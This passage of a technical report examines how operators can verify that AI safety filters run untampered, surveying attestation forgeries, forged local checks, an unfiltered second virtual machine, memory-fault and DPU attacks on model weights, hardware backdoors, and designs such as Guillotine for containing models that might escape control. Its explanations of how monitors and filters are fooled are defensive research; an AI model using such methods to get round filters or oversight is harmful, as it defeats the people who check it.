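AMD replied that no action was necessary, because BadFuse first requires another attack that exploits known flaws. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) dates the fix for that other attack to 2021. But the fix doesn't protect a remote verifier, because an operator can reinstall the old firmware, extract the seed and then claim to run the latest version. The verifier would have to refuse this whole generation of processors, or accept only individual chips whose history they know.

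### What the vendors promise to protect

Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for newer Xeon processors, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. The exclusion doesn't cover BadFuse, which needs no physical access.

The exclusion partly reflects a design trade-off. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeats. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel weakened the encryption when it raised the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, and it says a microcode update can't repair current processors.

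Vendors sometimes release updates against attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists updates against one such physical attack.

| Attack and date | What the attacker could do | Access needed | Special equipment | Products affected | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Forge attestations | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, 3rd-generation Xeon | Intel: out of scope |
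| Battering RAM, 2025 | Read and alter protected memory | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Intel: out of scope, but suggests integrity mode on newer Xeons |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Forge Intel attestations; extract signing keys from AMD virtual machines | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
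| RMPocalypse, October 2025 | Undermine memory integrity | Host administrator | None | AMD EPYC 7003 to 9005 | Firmware updates |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Corrupt a running program | Hypervisor | None | AMD EPYC 7003 to 9005 | AMD: updates |
| Google's TDX review, February 2026 | Take over a confidential virtual machine | Hypervisor | None | Intel TDX module 1.5 | Fixed in later versions |
| TDXRay, April 2026 | Recover users' prompts | Control of the host | None | Intel TDX | Intel: mitigate in software |
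| Fabricked, April 2026 | Undermine integrity | Host administrator | None | AMD EPYC 7003 to 9005 | AMD: updates |
| BadFuse, May 2026 | Forge attestations for any firmware version | Control of host software and firmware | None | AMD EPYC 7003 | No action |
| Code execution on AMD's security processor, August 2026 | Potentially run their own code there | Physical | Not published | AMD EPYC 7003 to 9005 | AMD: out of scope, but issued updates |

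The vendors' position suits a cloud customer who distrusts other tenants. An unrelated tenant can't open the server and doesn't control its hypervisor, so they can't carry out most of these attacks without first breaking out of their own virtual machine. Some risk remains, because a malicious confidential virtual machine could exploit the four memory leaks in Google's review, as could the hypervisor. The customer should insist on current firmware, and also has to trust the cloud company's technicians.

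A regulator who distrusts the operator that owns the machines should expect the attacks that the vendors exclude. The operator can open the servers, already controls their operating systems and can easily afford $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes. Without physical controls, an attestation from such an operator can reveal mistakes, such as a server still running last month's filter, but it can't rule out fraud.

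### Location checks and physical seals

A user who trusts a large cloud company but not the developer who rents its machines falls between these two cases. The developer can't tamper with hardware in the company's data centre, but could secretly run the filter on a server at home. An ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP attestation doesn't reveal where the machine is.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) ties the TEE's attestation to evidence from a trusted platform module, a security chip that sits in the same server and has a certificate from the cloud company. A developer would then need more than a stolen Intel key to pass off a home server as one in the data centre. The prototype runs on Intel TDX machines in Google's cloud but doesn't work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers that record what happens after launch.

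This design makes the cloud company part of the trusted computing base. Rezabek and colleagues consider that reasonable because the company would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own customers. But if the suspected operator owns the data centre, its certificate proves nothing.

The regulator can instead keep a list of approved chips and inspect the sites where they are kept. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying their certificates. Sealed server cages and cameras can reveal whether anyone has opened a machine. These controls have to begin before the operator first handles the chip, because a key copied before the inspector attaches the seal will still work afterward. They also don't stop software attacks such as BadFuse.

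### Bugs and changes after launch

An attestation stays valid even if an attacker takes over the filter program through a bug, perhaps by sending it a carefully written message. The attacker may then be able to read the signing key and sign false verdicts.

Gloria Z recommends a system image that contains little besides the kernel and the application, with no shell or package manager for an intruder to use. The evaluator can remove the old measurement from the approved list, but only after someone discovers a bug. Restarting the filter every day with a new signing key would limit how long a stolen key remains useful, but the attacker could get back in through the same flaw.

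The TEE's own software also has to be free of serious bugs, and that software keeps growing. Swidowski and colleagues report that version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. They could read that code, but not the source of MCHECK, the component that verifies the machine's configuration. The TEE's software seems far from meeting Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

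An attacker who compromises the kernel after launch can also replace files or libraries without altering the launch measurement. On TDX, software can record later events in additional registers, which helps if the recording program has not been compromised. Tinfoil, which offers private AI services, first runs a small measured program that enforces a measured configuration file. This protects the start of the service but does not stop an attacker from taking over the kernel later.

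Some inputs aren't measured even at launch. Shen and Qin cite work by Takekoshi and colleagues in which a malicious host ran its own code in a protected machine's kernel through hardware-description tables that the launch measurement didn't cover. Designers can fix this by having the tables measured or ignored, but they have to know about each gap first.

TDX 1.5 lets an operator move a running virtual machine to another server. Before the move, a helper program on each server checks the other server's software versions against a policy. After the move, the user's original attestation describes a server that no longer runs the filter, so the app should request a new attestation periodically during a long session.

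### Outdated firmware and revoked keys

Every attestation includes firmware version numbers, and the verifier decides which versions to accept. For Fabricked, AMD lists minimum version numbers of 29 for the EPYC 7003 series, 28 for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 5 for the 9005 series. A verifier who checks only the signature will keep trusting machines that lack the fix.

Vendors often publish these numbers late. AMD released its Fabricked fixes for standard servers in November and December 2025 but disclosed the flaw only in April 2026. The first StackWarp fixes appeared in mid-2025, but the public notice came in January 2026, and AMD added the values to check in February. Requiring the newest firmware immediately is safer than waiting for a notice, though it may lock out honest operators who haven't finished updating.

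The verifier's own software also needs updates. Intel (2026) disclosed in August that its library for checking TDX attestations could return too little detail to judge a platform's security.

The main remedy for a stolen key is revocation, in which the manufacturer marks the chip's certificate as invalid and verifiers reject any attestation that depends on it. Revocation cannot start until someone discovers the theft, which may never happen if the thief is careful. When a flaw affects a whole generation of processors, revoking every certificate would also cut off honest customers.

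### The manufacturer's keys

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA control the keys and certificates that make attestations believable. Gloria Z points out that anyone who obtains those keys, or can certify new ones, could produce valid attestations without owning a chip. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) acknowledges this dependence on manufacturers but still considers TEEs suitable for protecting academic integrity. The dependence is more worrying for a government that suspects a foreign manufacturer of working with that manufacturer's home state.

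A service can reduce its dependence on any one manufacturer by running the filter on processors from two manufacturers and releasing a message only if both copies sign a "safe" verdict. A dishonest manufacturer could then forge only one of the two verdicts. This costs about twice as much, and it helps much less against an operator with physical access, because the TEE.fail attack works on both Intel and AMD machines.

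Open hardware designs would let outsiders look for flaws before an attacker finds them. Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer AMD's security processor because AMD doesn't document how it protects the seed. Gloria Z says OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square are working on open designs, and that some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use them.

Even if a chip's design is published, the factory may not have followed it, and someone may have kept a copy of the keys. Physically unclonable functions address the risk of copied keys by deriving each chip's key from tiny manufacturing differences, so nobody has to load a key onto the chip. Someone still has to certify that the resulting public key belongs to a genuine chip.

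### The second deployment

An operator can leave the attested filter alone and have the hypervisor start a second virtual machine that runs a copy of the main model without the filter. Gloria Z notes that neither machine can detect the other, since isolation works in both directions. The first machine's attestations are all true, but they contain no information about the second.

The danger comes from users who have agreed with the operator to avoid the filter, since everyone else can reject unsigned answers. If another company owns the main model, it can release the weights only to measured programs that include a filter, so the second machine has no model to run. This doesn't help when the operator owns the model, and a forged attestation would defeat it.

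Otherwise, the regulator has to account for every machine. Gloria Z suggests comparing declared work with power use and network traffic, and setting surprise tasks that a GPU can complete in time only if the declared model is already in its memory. She considers a tight limit on undeclared computing an unsolved problem, even within a known data centre. Checking filters requires an especially tight limit because answering 1,000 messages a day without a filter would take only about 0.1% of the example service's capacity, which a power meter accurate to 1% could not detect.

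## What a check on the same hardware cannot show

An operator can run most of the checks described so far on the filter's own machine. A small program there can hash the weights every minute, send the filter known-answer tests, or re-run old verdicts on a clean copy. These checks use few resources and catch many mistakes. But an attacker who controls something that both the filter and the checker depend on, such as the operating system, can make the checker report that nothing is wrong.

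### How an attacker can forge a local check

A program reads files and memory through the operating system, which often runs on a hypervisor, and below both are the firmware and the hardware. Suppose an attacker controls the operating system on the example service's filter machine, has loaded altered weights, and keeps a clean copy of the original weights on disk, which takes up only 16 GB. When a checking program requests the weights to hash them, the operating system returns the clean copy, so the program computes the correct hash and reports no problem.

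A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this. Let D be the data that the checker would read on an intact machine, n the auditor's nonce and C the checking procedure. The auditor expects the answer C(D, n). An attacker who controls the shared layer has D, n and C, and so can compute that answer. Making C more complicated doesn't help if the attacker's machine can still run it. The attacker can also let the checker run correctly and then replace its report, because the report leaves the machine through the same layer.

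This argument assumes an attacker who has prepared for the check and fully controls the layer. An attacker who has only edited the settings file can't forge anything, so a local hash check that covers the file will catch the edit.

The forgery fails in three situations:

- **The checker has a secret that the layer can't read.** A TEE's signing key is such a secret, as long as the hardware protects it, which the attacks in the previous section show it doesn't always do. The list of known-answer tests is another, because an attacker who can't recognise the tests can't save the clean copy for them.
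- **The checker must answer faster than a forger could.** The attacker can compute C(D, n), but not in time.
- **The checker has its own physical path to the data.** It reads the messages or the memory through a cable or circuit that the attacker doesn't control.

### Answering faster than a forger

Software-based attestation uses the time limit. Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues introduced it in *SWATT* (2004) for embedded devices, the simple computers inside appliances and sensors. The verifier sends the device a random number. The device uses it to generate a random sequence of memory addresses, reads each one and mixes its contents into a checksum. The verifier has a copy of what the memory should contain, so it can compute the same checksum. It also times the reply.

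An attacker who has changed part of the memory has to keep the original contents elsewhere and redirect any read of the changed part. That requires an extra test before every read, which slowed SWATT's main loop by 13%. If a genuine reply takes 10 seconds, a forged one takes 11.3. The method works only if nobody can write a faster version of the loop, because an attacker could use the time saved to hide the extra test.

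*Pioneer* (2005), from largely the same research group, applied the idea to an ordinary computer with an Intel processor. It times only a short routine that checks its own code. That routine then hashes the program being verified and starts it.

Both methods suit servers poorly. A server's processor changes its clock speed with load and temperature, often by more than 13%. The verifier also has to know the exact processor model and be sure that no other computer is helping with the answer. Outside help is hard to rule out in a data centre, where faster machines are connected to the same network.

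SWATT is also slow on large memories, because its random reads have to visit every part of the memory, and covering n words takes about n·ln n reads. For 16 GB of weights in 8-byte words, that is about 43 billion reads, or 71 minutes on one processor core at 100 nanoseconds each. Pioneer avoids this delay, but an attacker can still change the weights after the check. *SAGE* (2023) adapted software-based attestation to NVIDIA's A100 GPUs, so the method isn't limited to old hardware. Data-centre operators have mostly adopted TEEs instead, however.

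### Faults without an attacker

Even without an attacker, a defective processor can give wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reports that Google found a few defective cores per several thousand machines. One core made a consistent mistake when encrypting data. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish, but decrypting it on the same core cancelled out the mistake and returned the original text, so a test that ran both steps on that core would have passed.

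Dixit and colleagues at Meta described another case in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). A processor calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The software used this kind of calculation to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and lost them.

Later figures show that such faults are rare but persistent. Alibaba tested more than a million processors for a 2023 study and found the defect in 3.61 of every 10,000. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs and, in a 2024 report, attributed 6 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption. At that rate, the five GPUs needed for the example service's filter would have about a 1% chance of such an event in a year. The risk may be higher, because Meta could count only the faults it noticed.

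For a filter, the remedy is to re-run verdicts on a different machine. A copy on the same defective GPU may repeat the mistake.

### Memory faults in AI serving

An attacker can sometimes cause hardware faults deliberately. Researchers have shown that a program can change bits in nearby memory that it has no permission to write to. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks work on some processor and GPU memory, including a GPU with error-correcting memory. Some of the attacks the paper surveys alter a model's weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests.

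Other attacks don't change the model's weights. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a single bit in the software that sends work from the main processor to the GPU. The process kept running, but the model wrote gibberish. Across four models, the text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely it is, rose by a factor of 15 to 2.5 million. Two defences meant to protect language models from such faults failed because they didn't cover this part of the software. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, but must be able to run a program on the same physical machine, and that machine's memory must be vulnerable.

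Many services monitor their components with a heartbeat, a regular signal that a process is still running. A heartbeat check would presumably have missed this fault, but a known-answer test would have caught it immediately because the filter was returning gibberish instead of a verdict.

The same kind of fault could also slow the computation without changing its output, by a factor of 97 to 125 in the physical tests. A filter that normally takes 0.4 seconds would then need about 39 to 50 seconds. If the enforcement point waits two seconds and then fails open, it would release every message before the filter returned its verdict.

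BlockJack alters the table that serving software uses to record which of a model's stored intermediate results belong to which request. The software keeps these results in memory so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. Changing an entry in the table made the model answer one customer's question partly from another customer's text. Across seven models and five judges, between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered answers in 248 medical scenarios recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the question. The developers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026 and proposed a patch.

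Neither team tested a guard model, but many services run guard models on the same serving software. A fault like BlockJack's could make the guard model classify the wrong text. The filter program would still hash the right message, so the signed record would pass every check at the enforcement point.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published an attack that changes a model's weights while they are in memory. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the demonstration, which used an NVIDIA platform, as a partnership with NVIDIA. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on the tampered hardware told someone with chest pain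 to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

The attack goes through one of two small computers that many servers contain. A data processing unit (DPU) handles network and storage traffic, and a baseboard management controller (BMC) lets staff manage the server remotely. An attacker who gets into the DPU can read and change the main machine's memory. The attack takes less than a minute. It generally requires access to a network that reaches the DPU or BMC, and someone must have turned off certain security settings. Scripps News reports that the researcher HD Moore disclosed several BMC vulnerabilities in the summer of 2026 that could provide a way in.

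Eclypsium (2025) announced a product that monitors the integrity of servers, firmware and GPUs in AI data centres, so the company benefits if customers take the threat seriously. But two independent hardware experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks work like other attacks that access memory directly. This is consistent with NVIDIA's reply that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry. NVIDIA also said that strong memory protections can block the attack, and Eclypsium replied that these protections have to be set up correctly.

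The demonstration altered models that answer questions. A guard model's weights sit in the same kind of memory, so an attacker could probably change them too, after the signature check at loading. A correctly configured confidential virtual machine and GPU should resist this attack, because they are designed partly to block other devices from protected memory.

The management controller (BMC) can also undermine checks at start-up. NVIDIA describes a security test in which testers used a server's BMC to turn off Secure Boot, the feature that stops a machine from starting with unsigned software. Geller (2026) writes in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that compromising any one hardware component could be enough to let an attacker change the weights.

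Some security companies now put their monitoring on the DPU. Express Computer's *Akamai brings security inside AI factories with NVIDIA* reports that Akamai and NVIDIA are moving the enforcement of security rules from the host to NVIDIA's BlueField-4 platform. Then an intruder who takes over the host's operating system can't simply switch the rules off. But if the DPU can reach the host's memory, an intruder who takes over the DPU controls both the monitor and the filter.

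### Degrees of separation

The table lists places where an operator could run a checker, from least to most separate from the filter.

| Where the checker runs | What it usually shares with the filter | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Another process | Operating system and memory | An intruder with administrator rights on the machine |
| Another virtual machine on the same server | Hypervisor, memory chips, DPU and BMC | A compromised hypervisor or DPU |
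| Another GPU in the same server | Main processor and the software that sends work to the GPUs | A fault or intruder in that software |
| Another server, same operator | Administrator accounts, updates and management network | A stolen password, or a BMC flaw that both servers have |
| A server with another vendor's hardware | Administrator accounts and often the same libraries | An insider, or a poisoned library |
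| Another organisation's server | Perhaps the weights, and the operator's choice of what to send | A backdoor planted before the tests, or messages that the operator holds back |

Moving the checker to another server probably gives the biggest improvement for the money. A round trip inside a data centre typically takes less than a millisecond, which is negligible next to the 0.4 seconds a verdict takes. The operator also needs to give the second server its own administrators and a separate management network. Otherwise, an intruder can still reach both servers with one stolen password or through the shared management network.

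A second GPU in the same server is much less independent than it looks. In the JITterFlip tests, changing one bit in the main processor's memory disrupted work on the GPU without any access to the GPU's own memory. If the same process sends work to both GPUs, that fault could affect both.

### Lockstep cores and watchdogs

Car makers have used separate checking hardware for decades, because a faulty processor can make a car accelerate or brake. Many car processors contain two lockstep cores, which run the same instructions on the same inputs. One core usually runs a cycle or two behind the other, so a brief dip in voltage affects them at different points in the program. A small circuit compares their outputs at every step and signals an error if they differ.

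Lockstep runs the same instructions on the same data in two cores and compares the results. It catches random faults in either core, but it can't catch altered data or a mistake in the program, because both cores produce the same wrong answer. A close equivalent for filters is to run the guard model on two GPUs, which doubles the hardware, and compare the scores, allowing for rounding differences. Two copies of a compromised guard model would agree, so the comparison would not reveal the compromise.

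A question-and-answer watchdog is a separate chip that tests the main processor. At regular intervals, it sends the processor a number, and the processor must run test calculations that turn the number into the right answer. The answer must arrive within a fixed window, neither too early nor too late. After several failures, the watchdog shuts off the part the processor controls, such as the motor that opens an engine's throttle. The watchdog has its own clock and its own wire to that motor, so it can act even if the processor has stopped responding.

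An operator can build a similar device for a safety filter. A small separate computer sends the filter test messages with known answers among the ordinary ones, checks the score and the response time, and cuts the main model's network connection after repeated failures. The tests must be kept more secret than in a car, where a watchdog often uses a small fixed set of questions.

### Guillotine

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a system that builds this separation into the computer running the AI model, to contain powerful models that might try to escape human control. An ordinary processor runs the hypervisor, which is the supervising software, on the same cores as the software it supervises, and this can leak information between them. Guillotine runs the model's software on "model cores" and the hypervisor on separate "hypervisor cores", and gives each group its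 own memory.

A model core has no physical connection to the hypervisor cores' memory, but a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory over a private connection, and switch it off. The model can't access a network, disk or GPU directly. It writes a request to shared memory, and a hypervisor core examines the request before carrying it out.

This gives a safety filter a physical path to its data. An input or output filter on the hypervisor cores receives everything that enters or leaves through the model's connections, and the model can't alter or bypass it. The supervising software can be fairly simple because it doesn't have to manage unfamiliar programs on its own cores. Mickens and colleagues want developers to prove this software correct, as seL4's developers did for their kernel.

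The design has no check on the filter itself. It treats the "misbehaviour detector" as a black box inside the trusted computing base. If someone has planted a backdoor in the detector, the hypervisor cores will still protect it from the model and act on its verdicts. The administrators' console and the hypervisor cores exchange heartbeats, and a missing one takes the system offline, but a wrong verdict from the detector doesn't interrupt them.

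This gap comes from the threat model, in which the model is the adversary and the administrators are partly trusted. At least five of the seven administrators must agree to loosen the system's restrictions, while three can tighten them. The same voting rule could protect a filter's settings, so that raising the filter's threshold would take five approvals, but the paper doesn't discuss this. Guillotine is a proposal and needs new chips, and nobody has published measurements of such a chip.

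### Network taps and independent clusters

Existing hardware can give an auditor's machine its own path to the messages. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. In an optical tap, a piece of glass splits the light, so half goes to the filter's server and half to the auditor's machine. The filter's server isn't involved in the copying and can't prevent it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using taps, devices that intercept the data passing between AI chips, to check whether countries keep agreements about AI. Both sides would vet the taps. "Trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure, would compare the intercepted data with the work a country has declared. Three of the six kinds of evidence in the plan come from people instead of devices: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence services.

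Baker and colleagues' plan covers thousands of chips running for months, and they warn that many of the technologies it needs don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. One unsolved problem is how to show from the recorded data that the chips did only the declared work.

Checking a filter's verdicts is easier. An 8-billion-parameter guard model fits on one GPU, so the auditor doesn't have to record traffic between chips. The auditor needs only the messages and the verdicts, and can re-run a sample. At 2,000 characters a message, the example service's traffic averages about 23 KB a second, which any tap can handle. Re-running 1% of the messages takes one machine 67 minutes a day, so the trusted cluster could be a single server in a locked cage.

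Encryption makes placing the tap harder. Messages are normally encrypted between the user and the service, so a tap on the outside cable copies text the auditor can't read. The auditor can put the tap behind the machine that decrypts the messages, but an attacker who controls that machine can choose what reaches the cable. Alternatively, each user's app can send a hash of each message directly to the auditor, who can check that every hash has a matching verdict. For a million messages a day, the 32-byte hashes total only 32 MB.

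### Why probes have to stay near the model

An activation probe reads numbers that exist only inside the main model's machine while the model is running, so it can't be as separate from that machine as a guard model can. This limit applies to any system that uses probes, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++.

An operator could send the activations to another server and run the probe there. If one layer of the main model produces 8,192 activations per token, at two bytes each, a 500-token exchange produces about 8.2 MB of data, roughly 4,000 times the size of its text. A million exchanges a day would average 95 MB a second, which a modern network can carry. The amount grows in proportion to the number of layers used.

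Sending the activations to a separate probe doesn't solve the main problem, because the main model's machine still supplies them. An attacker who controls that machine can send activations from a harmless exchange, and the probe will correctly give them a low score. A Guillotine hypervisor core could read the activations over its private connection, but they would still be misleading if someone had altered the main model's weights.

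To check the activations, the auditor must run the main model again on the same text. This is faster than generating the original answer, but the auditor needs a complete copy of the main model and enough GPUs to run it. For a large chatbot, that costs far more than the probe. The auditor can limit the cost by re-running only a small random sample.

The operator can also pair the probe with a text filter that runs on another server. In a cascade, that filter normally receives only the exchanges that the probe flags, so the operator should also send it a random sample of the exchanges that the probe passed. The main model's machine must not choose the sample.

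### Shared weights, shared suppliers and missing messages

Moving a copy of the filter to another building doesn't remove a backdoor that was in its weights before the tests. A different filter trained on separately collected data can help, but any causes of error the two filters share limit how much.

Suppliers can also be a common cause. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack built by university researchers that divides a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. Altered weights make at most three of the model's neurons respond strongly to a secret mark, and a circuit added to the chip detects this response and forces the attacker's chosen answer. With both parts in place, the simplest version worked every time on four sets of test images. On a clean chip, the altered model misclassified fewer than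 1% of the marked images, and two standard backdoor detectors found nothing.

HAMLOCK targets image classifiers on specialised chips, and nobody seems to have tried it on a guard model. If it worked on one, an evaluator who tested the weights on clean hardware would approve them. A recomputation audit on the same type of chip would repeat the false verdict, while an audit on another manufacturer's chip would give the right one and expose the discrepancy. Auditors who can afford it should use different hardware from the operator's. Complete independence is hard to achieve, since three companies make most of the world's memory chips. Baker and colleagues say that checking a scanned chip against its published design is an open research problem.

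The operator, or an attacker inside the service, can also withhold some messages from the separate checker. The checker still judges the rest correctly, so its results look normal. The service can prevent this by releasing only messages that the checker has signed, provided the attacker can't tamper with or bypass the component that enforces this rule.

If the operator is not trusted, users' apps can reject unsigned answers, but, as with attested filters, this doesn't stop users who are working with the operator. To stop them, the auditor has to control the enforcement point and place it on the only cable that connects the main model to the outside. Someone then has to check that there is no second cable. Mickens and colleagues want human inspectors to look for added or damaged hardware, and the inspectors could check the cables on the same visit.

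## Choosing checks for a service and acting when one fails

Every check uses computing power or staff time, and an operator could put the same resources into a filter that makes fewer mistakes. The better choice depends mainly on how often the filter makes mistakes when it has not been compromised.

### What integrity is worth

Suppose the intact filter misses a share m of harmful content, and on a fraction q of days undetected tampering makes it pass everything. The expected share released is

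(1 − q)·m + q = m + q(1 − m).

The term m comes from ordinary mistakes and q(1 − m) from tampering. Take q = 1%, or three to four days a year. The example service, which receives 1,000 harmful messages a day, would then release these daily averages:

| Miss rate m | Released by mistake | Added by tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 460 | 5 |
| 5% | 50 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 |

The two sources are equal when the miss rate m is q/(1 + q), just under 1%. Below that, tampering is the larger risk. Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of unsafe content in Jin and colleagues' test. At that rate, lowering m by one percentage point would stop about 10 more unsafe messages a day, twice as many as ending all tampering would.

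An operator can lower q by detecting tampering sooner. If broad tampering happens once a year and known-answer tests expose it within a day, q is 1/365, or 0.27%. At m = 5%, tampering then adds fewer than 3 messages a day on average.

These averages treat q as fixed, but attackers choose the easiest route. If the filter misses 46% of harmful messages and each attempt is independent, three attempts get at least one message through 84% of the time (1 − 0.54³), so few attackers would bother to tamper with it. At m = 0.1%, that chance falls to 0.3%, and bribing an administrator may look easier. An operator who improves the filter should expect q to rise.

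Targeted tampering needs a separate estimate. At m = 5%, the ten marked messages a day in the example add as many releases as broad tampering that occurs on 1% of days.

### Llama Guard's miss rate

The 46% comes from one dataset, and other tests give different figures. *Safety-Flag* found a lower miss rate of 34.5% for Llama Guard 3, with false alarms on 4.8% of harmless items. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 37% of harmful requests and 46% of harmful answers, and that Llama Guard 4 performed about the same. Llama Guard 3 did worse on specialist questions. *ExpGuard* (2026) found that, with false alarms limited to 1%, it missed 52% of harmful prompts about finance, 63% about law and 79% about medicine.

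Miss rates also vary with the type of misuse. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), with false alarms limited to 10%, Llama Guard 4 missed 17% of cases on a track about splitting up harmful tasks and 51% on one about injected instructions. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed nearly all of a set of harmful requests that the main model had answered. A filter adds protection only when the main model would comply with a harmful request, so an operator should measure m on such requests from its own traffic.

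A different guard model may reduce m but cause more false alarms. In *Safety-Flag*, WildGuard missed only 10.9% of harmful items but wrongly flagged 13.1% of harmless ones.

### Why m may never reach zero

Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that for some language models no fast input filter can work. They published a peer-reviewed version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

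The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. In one well-known puzzle, the solver must compute r^(2^t) modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the solver has to start with r and square t times in a row, and extra computers don't help. The maker knows the primes and can use a shortcut. If r = 2, t = 10 and n = 3 × 11 = 33, the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, keeps the remainder 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16.

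In the theorem, a puzzle conceals a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to solve the puzzle and then obeys the request. The filter has too little time, and can't even distinguish such prompts from innocent ones. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter is much cheaper to run than the model. In lecture notes on the theorem, MIT (2026) gives the filter T^ε steps when the model takes T, where ε is a constant below 1. If T is 10¹² and ε is 0.9, the filter gets about a sixteenth of the model's steps.
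- The filter's makers can query the model, but the filter doesn't see the model's weights. An activation probe reads the model's internal numbers, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good probe.
- The model solves such puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues conceded in 2025 that this behaviour may be contrived. In the later version, they compare it to models that behave differently in training and in use, but the resemblance is loose.

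In a stronger variant, where the model and a user share a secret key, no polynomial-time filter can recognise the harmful prompts, even if the filter is larger than the model. Somebody who altered the main model could therefore get harmful requests past an input filter, even if the filter is intact and its verdicts are signed and obeyed. The operator should keep a signed manifest for the main model as well as the filter.

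Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for output filters, but it concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem has little bearing on openly dangerous instructions, which an output filter can recognise. Neither result gives a lowest possible value for m.

### What is available, and against whom

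The right checks depend on who might tamper. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways of governing AI models while they run, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. Fifteen of them rest on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. Ansari then rates each one against different adversaries, including the "deployer", the company that runs the model. These are the ratings for five of the twenty:

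| Mechanism | Readiness | Low-capability deployer | Medium-capability deployer | State-level deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filtering | Now | Adequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| TEE attestation | 2–3 years | Partial | Adequate | Partial |
| Signed tool calls | Now | Adequate | Adequate | Partial |
| Rate limits | Now | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Cryptographic proofs of inference | 5–10 years | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |

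Seventeen of the twenty are inadequate against a state-level deployer, and the other three, shown in the table, are only partly adequate. A state can run models on its own machines, away from any commercial platform's filters and logs, and might also compromise the keys that attestations rely on.

The ratings are judgements, not test results. A second person re-rated the readiness of seven mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating. Attestation is rated only partial against a weak deployer but adequate against a stronger one, which seems odd. Proofs are rated inadequate because no provider sells them, not because a deployer could forge one. The scheme has no separate category for insiders, who are the main concern in the second of the three cases below.

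### A small firm that rents its guard model

Suppose a firm sends all 10,000 of its daily messages to a company that hosts Llama Guard 3. The firm trusts its own staff but can't see what the host runs. The most likely adversary is a host that saves money by substituting a compressed or different model, as some providers in Yang's study did, knowingly or not.

The firm needs its own code to withhold a message unless a verdict arrives, and a log of the model version named in each reply. It should also send 20 known-answer tests a day, which add 0.2% to the filter's bill. If a substituted model changes 2% of the test verdicts, the firm has a 33% chance of noticing within a day and a 94% chance within a week.

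Llama Guard's weights are public, so the firm can also rent a graphics processor and re-run the day's messages on a trusted copy. Re-running all 10,000 takes little more than an hour, so a firm this size can afford a complete audit, though a large service may not be able to. The tests and re-runs don't delay users because they happen separately from live requests. Attesting the firm's own code would add cost without verifying the host's machine, which is the firm's concern.

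The re-runs can't reveal a backdoor that was in the weights before publication. If the host keeps the weights secret, the firm can't re-run anything, and targeted tampering goes undetected unless a second filter flags it. If the firm's filter has a miss rate like Llama Guard's, the firm should probably spend any additional money on a better filter rather than on more checks.

### A large developer that worries about insiders

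The example service runs its own filter, and its likely adversary is an employee with administrator rights on some of its systems. The developer's main defence is to make sure that no single person can change both the filter and the evidence about it. It needs at least the following:

- a signed manifest that includes the template, policy text and thresholds, with two people approving each change
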